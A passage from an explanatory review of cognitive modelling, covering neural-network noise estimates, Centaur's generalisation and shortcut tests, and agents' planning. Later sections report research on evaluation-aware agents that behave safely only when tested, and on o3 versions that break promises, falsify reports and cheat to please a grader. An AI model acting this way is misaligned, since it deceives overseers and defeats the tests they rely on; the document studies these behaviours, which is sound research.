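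They proposed a second measure of noise, the point in training at which a network's predictions for new data stop improving because it starts to memorise chance patterns in the training data. Networks trained on noisier players reached this point sooner, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74 across the three types.

The team then studied 54 people aged 14 to 24 who had done the task three times. The usual cognitive model predicted people with lower IQs less well (the correlation between IQ and fit was 0.28). If these people were using a strategy missing from the model, the network should have improved predictions most for them. But the improvement was similar at every level of IQ, and the network's predictions peaked earlier in training for people with lower IQs. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that people with lower IQs made noisier choices, rather than that the model suited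 them less well.

Reviewers for the journal *eLife* thought the method could be valuable but considered the evidence incomplete. One pointed out that the simulated players differed so much that ordinary checks on their behaviour would have told them apart. The result for real people is the absence of a difference, so it doesn't show that the method can detect a wrong model outside simulations. The network also needed training on data from more than 500 other people, which most experiments can't provide.

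Another reviewer questioned the assumption that the network captures every predictable pattern in a person's behaviour. Recurrent networks can struggle with patterns that span many trials, so a person with an unusual but consistent strategy could look noisy. The best point to stop training may also depend on things other than noise, such as how quickly a person learns. These objections leave the explanation for the IQ difference open, especially with only 54 people.

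### Is random exploration really random?

In the horizon task, the noise parameter may reflect useful behaviour. People's first free choice is more variable when they have six free choices than when they have one, and many researchers see this as random exploration, a simple way to try options that may prove useful later. But the extra variability could also come from a strategy that the standard model can't express.

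Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tested this with 1,392 people and about 169,000 games. The standard model adds up the difference in average reward between the two machines, a bonus for the less familiar one and a bias towards one side, then divides the total by a noise parameter. If the total is 10 points, a noise level of 5 gives an 88% chance of choosing the favoured machine, and a noise level of 10 gives 73%.

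On held-out games, seven kinds of neural network predicted choices better than the standard model, with pseudo-R² values between 0.312 and 0.385, compared with 0.217. Some of the variation that the standard model treated as noise was therefore predictable. Choices in the longer games were still harder to predict than those in the shorter ones.

| Version of the analysis | Standard model, one free choice / six | Networks (average), one free choice / six |
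|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 80.7% / 73.2% | 81.1% / 73.1% |
| Allowing for differences between people | 79.9% / 73.7% | 81.9% / 75.9% |
| Each person's first game only | 88.1% / 76.7% | 82.8% / 75.3% |

The networks that could identify each person predicted only about two percentage points more choices correctly than the standard model fitted to each person. Much of their advantage in pseudo-R² must therefore come from better probabilities rather than from changes in which machine was predicted.

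The gap between short and long games is also smaller for the networks in the first-game analysis, but they did worse than the standard model on both, probably because one game per person gave them too little data. In another version, where the networks carried information over from earlier games, a gap of 5.4 points remained.

In the longer games, choices became more predictable as people had fewer left to make. Random exploration should produce this pattern, since trying things at random is most useful early on. An earlier team had also given people the same games twice. Someone whose choice depended only on the game would choose the same machine both times, while someone who picked machine A with a fixed 70% chance would make the same choice both times in only 58% of games. A substantial part of the variability in people's choices, though not all of it, was inconsistent between repeats.

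The paper's title is still stronger than its evidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap doesn't prove that the choices are irreducibly random. People's gaze, boredom and alertness could have influenced their choices, and the data included none of these. The study makes it much less likely that the extra noise comes only from using too simple a model, but it can't rule out unrecorded causes.

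### Finding what the four-in-a-row model missed

Researchers have also used neural networks to find faults in the four-in-a-row model. They had almost 10.9 million games that people had played against a computer on a mobile app. They trained 25 networks of increasing size to predict the human moves, and stopped when larger networks no longer predicted much better.

The largest network predicted 41.7% of new moves exactly, with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.87 per move. The cognitive model predicted 34.9% exactly, with an NLL of 2.17. The cognitive model had already beaten many alternatives, but the network's better predictions show that not all of the cognitive model's remaining error was noise.

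The model's own mistakes were a poor guide to what was missing. It favoured a different move from the player in about 2.7 million positions, but most positions beyond the opening occurred only once, and many of the worst predictions were for moves that looked like human slips. The researchers instead looked for positions where the model disagreed most with the network, which had learned from similar positions across millions of games. They found three patterns and added each to the model:

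- People often open in a corner, for no strategic reason.
- People usually block an immediate threat, while the model often ignored it in favour of an attack elsewhere.
- People sometimes play next to a row of pieces that no longer has room to become four.

The second change improved predictions the most. The model had assigned such high values to attacking moves that it discarded the blocking move before searching further, and a new weight on immediate threats fixed this. Adding the third pattern as well brought no further improvement.

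Even so, the improved model closed only about a tenth of the gap in NLL between the original model and the network. The network's only input was also the board, not the player's identity, so any differences between players that can't be inferred from the board still counted as noise.

The missing threat weight could have affected what the other parameters seemed to measure. The original model could miss a threat in two ways, by overlooking the pattern or by discarding the blocking move too early. If one happened too often, a fitting program could partly compensate by making the other rarer. A player's estimated rate of overlooking patterns would then depend on both the player's attention and a flaw in the model's search.

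## Does a fitted model predict behaviour in new conditions?

A model can predict well even when a wrong value for one parameter compensates for a flaw elsewhere in its equations. If the conditions change, the two errors may no longer cancel. Held-out choices from the same experiment are unlikely to reveal this, because they come from the same conditions as the choices used for fitting.

Suppose a player knows two slot machines well. Machine A pays out on 80% of plays and machine B on 20%, and the player picks A 90% of the time. A Q-learner with a low learning rate and an inverse temperature of about 3.7 predicts this behaviour as well as the fixed rule "choose A with probability 0.9". On further plays at the same odds, both have a mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) of about 0.33. If the odds swap and the player comes to choose B 90% of the time, the Q-learner's NLL returns to about 0.33 once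 its values have settled, but the fixed rule's rises to 2.08, three times the NLL of random guessing.

### Four kinds of new data

Researchers say that a model "generalises" when it passes any of several quite different tests.

| What is new | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Later choices by the same person in the same task | The model did more than memorise chance patterns |
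| Subjects | People whose choices the researchers kept out of the fitting | Different people share the pattern |
| Task version | The same game with a new story, new odds or an extra option | The predictions don't depend on that detail |
| Task | A logic test, for a model fitted to gambling games | Something the model learned applies across tasks |

Most of the scores described so far come from new trials or new subjects, so they don't show how well a model would predict behaviour in a new version of the task or in a different task. Fitted parameters may not carry over, since a person's learning rate in one task often fails to predict their rate in another.

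### Centaur on modified tasks

Centaur, the language model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, has undergone more of these tests than most models. Its developers report three main tests in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, each further from the training data than the last. The table gives the mean NLL of people's responses.

| New material | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
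|---|---|---|---|
| The two-step task with a story about magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | n/a |

The first test changed little except the wording, because Centaur's training data included the two-step task with a story about spaceships. The second changed the structure, though the training data included bandits with two options and with more than three. The cognitive model hardly transferred to the second test, since guessing among three options has an NLL of 1.10, so Centaur's large lead over it is less impressive than it looks. Llama is the more demanding comparison, and Centaur clearly beat it.

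Centaur's developers deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur gave people's responses a typical probability of about 0.19, compared with 0.15 for Llama, so fine-tuning helped even in an unfamiliar domain. This score is hard to judge because the developers saw no sensible way to transfer a cognitive model to the task for comparison. They also report that Centaur predicted behaviour well in six other types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

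But Centaur does not predict behaviour equally well in every new task. Card sorting was also missing from its training data, and there it predicted people's behaviour less well than the specialised model that Namazova and colleagues used. A specialised model does, however, have an obvious advantage in its own task.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks or the sequences?

Centaur might predict well from earlier choices without using much information about the task, like the rule that repeats the last choice. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated the choice history from the task information. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models even when its input contained no psychological task. In other tasks, it predicted poorly once they removed the choice history.

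Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test at Zhejiang University. They took the four tasks in which Centaur predicted people best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

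When Centaur received no instructions or the misleading order, it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama on two. When it received only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. It always predicted best with the original text.

Centaur was instructed to output J, and its score measured agreement with people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* instead gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

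Centaur clearly didn't follow the instruction. If people press J half the time, a model that gives J a probability of 0.99 has a mean NLL of 2.31, far worse than guessing. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The experiment supports the second part of that conclusion better than the first. Centaur's developers trained it to predict what the person in a transcript does next. In these transcripts, the person had apparently been told to press J but kept pressing other keys as well. Even a model that understands the instruction could reasonably predict that this person would keep pressing other keys. The prediction for the first trial would be more informative, because the person hasn't yet disobeyed the instruction.

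*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) takes this view of Centaur further. It describes an imaginary observer who compares what Centaur does in each of the 12,720 possible pairs of its 160 experiments. The observer judges that Centaur does the same task in both experiments of every pair, which is to continue a story about someone in an experiment. On this view, people do different tasks when they sort cards and when they gamble, while Centaur only continues different stories. Good predictions across many experiments would then show that Centaur is good at continuing such stories, which is useful, but not that it has a general ability like the one people use to do the experiments.

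Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding's results don't refute the wider programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with the full text. But he thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

### Smaller models and missing parts of the prompt

Oh and Gobet (2026) tested both transfer and shortcuts more thoroughly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Centaur's data, compared with Centaur's own 70 billion parameters.

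Model size made very little difference to predictions for new participants in the training experiments. The eight most easily compared models had mean negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) between 0.51 and 0.54, about the same as the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur. With larger adapters (trainable additions to a model's weights), even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the reproduction.

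Oh and Gobet then tested the models on 18 experiments outside the training data. The same eight models now had NLLs between 0.79 and 1.03, so the typical probability they gave to a person's response ranged from 0.36 to 0.45. The next table shows how much a tenfold increase in size reduced the NLL.

| Model family | Training experiments, before / after fine-tuning | New experiments, before / after fine-tuning |
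|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 / 0.014 | 0.118 / 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 / 0.026 | 0.204 / 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage in the training experiments but left most of it in new experiments. A researcher who compared models only on new participants in the training experiments would therefore see almost no reason to prefer a large one.

Fine-tuning also helped less reliably outside the training experiments. On new participants, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on new experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that fine-tuned models can estimate how predictable people are in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, but that nobody has validated them for this purpose elsewhere.

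More participants of the same kind would probably add little, since each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain than the last. More kinds of experiment might help more, but Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every subset, so they couldn't measure this. The data also don't track any one person across experiments, so they can't show whether a model could use a person's behaviour in one task to predict their behaviour in another.

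To find out what information the models use, Oh and Gobet removed parts of the prompt in stages. They measured the effect by retention:

retention = (NLL of guessing − NLL with the altered prompt) / (NLL of guessing − NLL with the full prompt)

For two options, guessing has an NLL of 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the full prompt and 0.48 with an altered one, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so it retains 84% of that advantage. The averages below come from eight models and 27 experiments.

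| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full | 100% |
| No task instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" instead of what people saw and the feedback they got | −12% |
| Choice history only | −26% |

The last two prompts also included a minimal statement of the possible responses. Hiding what people saw and the feedback they got accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, and removing the instructions accounted for only 12.5%.

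These results make it unlikely that the models predict mostly by continuing a sequence of choices, without using information about the task. They also help to explain the earlier findings. Removing the instructions makes predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding found, because the trial descriptions contain most of the useful information. Choice history alone is enough to predict choices well in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across tasks.

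The 75.7% figure still needs careful interpretation. A model that had only lost information could guess, which would give a retention of zero. Negative retention means that the models made confident mistakes. The models had never seen placeholders in training, so some of the loss may come from the strange text rather than the missing information. Oh and Gobet ran this test on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the result is indirect evidence about Centaur.

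A second test shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one task, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trial is independent of the others. Shuffling barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another task, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in this task. A model that had learned the structure of both tasks would show this pattern, but a model that ignored earlier trials in the first task would also produce the first result.

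### Agents that behave differently when tested

So far, the new conditions have been different experiments, and participants had no particular reason to change their behaviour just because researchers would later test a model on their choices. Some agents may respond to signs that they are being tested. Their behaviour in tests might then be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere, however many tests they take.

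Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. He calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be a standard opening line in the prompt or an unusual mix of questions. An agent can meet this definition without understanding that it is being tested, for example if it fails when a familiar cue is missing.

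A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent behaves in every possible situation, and a test protocol E produces data D. For a true hypothesis θ*, the indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that gives the same probabilities to all the data the test could produce:

P(D | θ, E) = P(D | θ*, E) for every possible D

Repeating the same test can't shrink this set, because everything in it predicts the same results.

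The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include ones in which the agent responds to Z.
3. At least two hypotheses give the same behaviour in all the tested histories but different behaviour in others.

Therefore, no analysis of the test results can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any record depends on what the evaluator does, which signals the agent receives, and how the agent acts on them. During the test, all three are the same under both hypotheses, so each record has the same probability under both.

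The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which is already that two hypotheses agree in every situation the evaluator observes. Evaluation awareness makes this assumption more plausible. Testing a representative sample of situations might normally address the problem, but an agent that can detect the sample can behave differently in it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in tests but are present only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

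| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

He also trained a small language model to behave differently when its prompt signalled a test, which shows that ordinary training can produce such an agent.

The same paper limits how far behaviour can change between testing and deployment. If I is the information that the signal carries about which of the two is happening, measured in natural-log units, then

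largest difference in the probability of any action ≤ √(2 × I)

If the guardrails are the agent's only clue, I is about 0.22 and the limit is 66 percentage points, which is consistent with the 48-point difference in the simulation. With no information, the limit is zero. Making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use therefore makes their results more informative, but it is hard to know which clues an agent can pick up.

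### The case for better behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, are more optimistic about what behaviour can reveal. They argue that a score often fails to distinguish between agents because it records only the outcome. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, but anyone who watched the negotiations could tell them apart.

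Some researchers argue for studying artificial agents as scientists study animals and people, by observing what they do, changing their surroundings and interpreting how their behaviour changes. In one of their examples from robotics, trained controllers and a simple rhythmic controller did about equally well on standard walking tests. When noise was added to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, while the simple one, which doesn't use sensors, kept working.

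This is consistent with Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which holds the test protocol fixed. Adding sensor noise creates a new protocol, under which hypotheses that previously made the same predictions can make different ones. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and rule out many hypotheses. He denies only that passing them identifies how the agent behaves everywhere. Cherep and colleagues offer a way to keep ruling out hypotheses, but they don't show when a researcher could be sure that only one is left.

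### Changing what an agent believes

The most useful change is one for which rival explanations predict different behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

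The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for choices on which the two would differ. One was the stylistic choice between building a Python list with a loop and building it with a more compact expression called a comprehension.

| What the model believes | A model that follows users writes | A model that follows the grader writes |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer loops | Loops | Loops |
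| The grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Loops | Comprehensions |
| The grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |

Stating these preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may not believe them or may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' style. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

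Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents that described who preferred what, without showing any AI model acting on those preferences. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and a second copy trained on the reverse. The measure was

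grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The researchers had to set the two preferences against each other to find out whom a model was trying to please. In early trials, they taught models about one party at a time, which left this unclear. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to respect EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

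They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They used three features of programming style and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs, which required 36 further-trained models for each version. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so later versions weren't simply more responsive to any preference they had learned.

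The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
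|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, where a model could falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version. The gaps are more informative than the individual percentages because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general.

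The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A record of it keeping promises under a grader that rewards honesty would not predict what it does under a different grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of the work, gives a simple example of the same tendency without any implanted beliefs. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

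To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training. The method also worked on models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original.

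The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Implanting a belief also creates a new model, and the researchers didn't check broadly for unintended changes. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might not care about the grader or might not recall the documents during the task. More capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs, which would bring back the problem of evaluation awareness.

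The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself in training, because both would follow the grader in these tests. A further experiment might separate them by teaching a model that the grader's scores no longer affect anything. A model that values approval for its own sake should still try to please the grader, while one protecting another goal would no longer have a reason to.

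## Checking fitted models against agents whose computations are visible

Researchers who fit a model to a person's choices usually have no direct record of the process they want to infer, but they often have one when the agent is artificial. A program that plans by search can log the positions it considers, and a language model may write out its reasoning before it chooses. Anyone with access to a network's weights can also record its internal activity and change it. Researchers can then check whether the process they inferred from behaviour is the one the agent used.

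### AlphaZero agents in four-in-a-row

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by playing against itself, combines a neural network with search. For each position, the network outputs a value, which estimates who will win, and a policy, which gives every possible move a probability. The search then explores one line of play after another. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest

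Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found after that move, and P is the policy's probability for the move. The search has tried the move n times and visited the position N times. The constant c controls how strongly the policy influences the search.

Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, studied agents of this kind in four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to model human planning. Zheng and colleagues could read planning depth and the quality of the values directly from the agents instead of inferring them from moves.

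Planning depth increased with training, as it had with practice in the models fitted to people. The number of searches per move was fixed, but the agents' policies had become more concentrated on a few moves, so the same number of searches reached further ahead. As a rough illustration, if searches spread evenly over ten moves at every position, it takes 110 of them to cover everything up to two moves ahead (10 + 100). If they spread over only three, 120 searches cover everything up to four moves ahead (3 + 9 + 27 + 81).

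In the human model, planning depth depends mainly on how soon the search stops, so deeper planning mostly means more search. If researchers had fitted that model to the AlphaZero agents' moves alone, they might have concluded that the agents searched longer, because the model has no separate policy that could explain the change.

Zheng and colleagues also used a regression to test how planning depth, value quality and policy quality related to the agents' playing strength. They then swapped components between agents to test whether a better component makes an agent stronger or merely tends to appear in stronger agents. Depth and value quality both contributed, but policy quality contributed most, and depth mattered less late in training. A researcher who measured only depth and strength would have seen them rise together and could easily have overestimated how much depth mattered.

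An agent can also play well despite gaps in its planning. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero played four-in-a-row well but failed 93% of puzzles. In an earlier version of the study, they reported a 45% failure rate on 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. The top eight agents in that version were rated above the best human player, by an average of 90 Elo points. The two failure rates differ too much to support a precise figure, but both are high for such strong players.

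The earlier version also reported that a simple classifier, or probe, could detect three pieces in a row from the network's activity but not two in a row, a pattern that the human model uses. Adding a value function with the missing patterns improved puzzle accuracy by 13% in the earlier version and 15% in the later one. Failing the puzzles doesn't prove that the agents couldn't find the wins, however. An agent trained only to win isn't rewarded more for a quick win than for a slow one, so it may fail a puzzle and still win the game.

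### Search trees in language models' reasoning

Many language models write long passages of reasoning, called reasoning traces, before they answer. In a board game, they often use these traces to work through moves and replies. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models, counting different reasoning settings separately. They analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, which gave them 9,696 traces.

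GPT-5 converted each of the language model's traces into a search tree, which lists the first moves the model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. A person also converted 140 traces by hand. The two trees were identical for 75% of these traces and had the same maximum depth for 98.6%. GPT-5 missed and added moves about equally often at each depth, so its errors didn't make the search look systematically shallower than it was.

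The trees were shallow. The longest line in a tree averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the language model, compared with estimates of 4 to 6 for people. These figures measure different things, because the figures for language models count moves they wrote down, while the estimates for people come from a fitted model of a search that nobody observed.

Language models that built larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at the higher of its two levels of reasoning effort. When Chen and colleagues used both breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth to predict win rates, only breadth helped. This is weak evidence that depth has no effect, because there were few players and breadth and depth were correlated.

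### Four models of how a language model uses its tree

It matters more whether the language models used the deeper parts of their trees. In the human study, the tree was hidden and had to be inferred by fitting a model. Here the researchers had the tree and could fit models of how it led to a move. Each fitted model gives a position s a score h(s), a weighted sum of piece patterns much like the one in the human model. The models differ in how they turn these scores into a value V(s) for the position after each candidate move.

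| Cognitive model | Value of a position |
|---|---|
| Full-tree | At the end of a line, V(s) = h(s). Elsewhere, V(s) is the highest value among the next positions if the language model is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is |
| Myopic | V(s) = h(s), ignoring everything after the candidate move |
| Discount | At the end of a line, V(s) = h(s). Elsewhere, V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (highest or lowest next value, as in the full-tree model) |
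| No-tree | V(s) = h(s), for every legal move, whether or not the trace considered it |

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the discount model becomes the myopic model, and at 1 it becomes the full-tree model. All four models turn values into choice probabilities with a softmax whose inverse temperature is 1.

Suppose a trace lists two candidate moves. Move A leads to a position that scores 1.0, and the trace lists two replies, which lead to positions that score −0.5 and 0.8. Move B leads to a position that scores 0.6, and the trace lists no replies. A third legal move, C, would score 0.9, but it is not in the trace.

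| Cognitive model | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −0.5 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Myopic | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 41% |
| No-tree | 1.0 | 0.6 | 39% (C gets 35%) |

If the language model plays A, the myopic model gains the most. If it plays B, the full-tree model does.

Chen and colleagues had enough data to fit these models to 13 of the 14 language models. The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, the myopic model was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero in every case. For people, by contrast, models that searched had predicted moves better than a myopic one.

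The myopic model also beat the no-tree model, so the trees still contained useful information. Knowing which moves a language model had considered helped predict its choice, especially when it had considered only a few.

Model recovery worked for 12 of the 13, and the exception had the smallest data set. The researchers also replaced the human-inspired patterns with a more general set, in case the originals favoured shallow evaluation. The myopic model still beat the full-tree model for all 13, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them, including both versions of GPT-OSS-120B. Those three may have made some use of later positions.

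The full-tree model tends to undervalue moves when the trace lists replies to them, and these checks don't correct for that. If the trace lists no reply to a move, the model scores the position straight after that move. If the trace lists replies, the model scores the position after the opponent has answered, which usually looks worse for the player. This is part of the reason A loses value in the example. If language models write more about the moves they end up choosing, the full-tree model will undervalue those moves even when the deeper analysis influenced the choice. Model recovery can't detect this problem because its simulated players follow one of the two rules exactly.

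### Removing parts of the reasoning

The researchers therefore edited the traces of three language models directly. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to label each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead the analysis went. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave the language model the shortened trace as its own reasoning, and had it choose a move again. The table shows how often its move changed. The last column gives the results when the researchers made the same edits to the longest analysis of a move the language model had not chosen.

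| Edit to the trace | Analysis of the chosen move | Analysis of an unchosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole analysis removed | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs that look one move ahead restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Paragraphs about the opponent's reply also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The analysis before it therefore influenced the choice, and the shallow part was almost enough to reproduce it.

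This is stronger evidence than the model comparison because the researchers changed the reasoning itself. But it doesn't rule out that deep analysis had some influence. A paragraph that mentions only the candidate move could include a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the language model reached by looking further ahead. Restoring the paragraph would then also restore the result of that deeper analysis. Some of the 32% to 60% may also arise because a shortened trace still discusses the original move's rivals but no longer discusses the move itself.

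The last edit restored only paragraphs that dealt solely with the opponent's replies. It left out paragraphs that followed a line for three or more moves. The experiment shows that the language models could usually reach the same choice without this material, but not that the material had no effect on their original choice.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models generate deep lookahead but don't act on it. Their two methods make that the most likely explanation, at least for written lookahead in this game. But a written trace is not the network's internal computation. A network might evaluate later positions in its activations without writing about them, or write out a line of play that doesn't affect its decision. All of the language models they analysed also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may use their reasoning differently.

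### Comparing a trained network with an ideal learner

Researchers who want to describe a network's own computation can compare its internal states with those of a known algorithm. For example, the networks trained on the two-step task had choice probabilities close to those of a latent-state learner, but their internal states might still have been organised differently.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made this comparison for 14 simple tasks: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. They trained recurrent networks by meta-learning, the method that had produced the networks for the two-step task. For every task, they could calculate the Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of the evidence so far. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as this agent and earned almost the same rewards.

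For the internal comparison, they borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some mapping φ matches each state of N to a state of M and meets two conditions for every state s and input x:

- M gives the same output in state φ(s) as N does in state s.
- If x takes N from s to s′, then x takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).

Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. Real networks have continuous states and small errors, so the researchers trained another network to find the best mapping and measured how much the matched states and outputs differed.

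The ideal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the ideal agent accurately. Predicting a biased coin shows how this can happen. The ideal agent stores only the number of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. If it started by treating every bias as equally likely, it now gives heads a probability of 0.6. A network may make the same prediction after both sequences but store them as different states. Both of the network's states then map to the ideal agent's one state, but that one state can't map back to both.

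Mikulik and colleagues think that their networks stored more than they needed because training never rewarded them for forgetting irrelevant details. Ji-An and colleagues later found a similar history effect, in which a network's response to an event varied slightly with the order of earlier events. The title of Mikulik and colleagues' paper claims more than the results support. Their networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and tracked the same information, but were not fully equivalent to them.

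In the study's bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had states that mapped well to the ideal agent's. A large random network tends to give every sequence of inputs its own pattern of activity, and a flexible mapping can recover almost anything about the past from those patterns. Finding a fitted model's variable, such as a belief or a value, in a network's activity therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it, let alone that the network uses it. For this reason, Mikulik and colleagues compared outputs as well as states.

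Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested a similar idea by controlling what an agent could remember. In their simplest task, one of two machines always paid out and the other never did. An ordinary agent guessed on the first play, remembered the result, and averaged 9.5 rewards over ten plays. A second agent lost its memory after every play, but from the second play onwards the researchers told it which machine paid out. It learned to behave the same way and also averaged 9.5.

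Alver and Precup concluded that the first agent's memory acts as a belief about which task it is in. The experiment shows that such a belief would be enough to produce the behaviour, but they did not check whether the first agent's memory contained one, so their conclusion is mostly an inference from behaviour.

### Looking for prediction errors in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) searched a language model for the variables of an ordinary fitted model. They had Llama 3 70B play a simplified two-step task in which each action always had the same result. The first choice led to one of two states, and only the second choice gave a reward.

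They fitted three models to Llama's choices. Q-learning had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for a myopic version that valued only immediate rewards. A third model, which predicted that Llama would repeat its past actions, was a weak baseline because it scored 5,745, worse than guessing.

In a task with several steps, Q-learning uses a prediction error that includes what the agent expects to gain later:

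error = reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − (Q of the action just taken)

The parameter γ sets how much future rewards count, and the myopic version sets it to zero. The researchers searched Llama's internal activity for the temporal-difference error.

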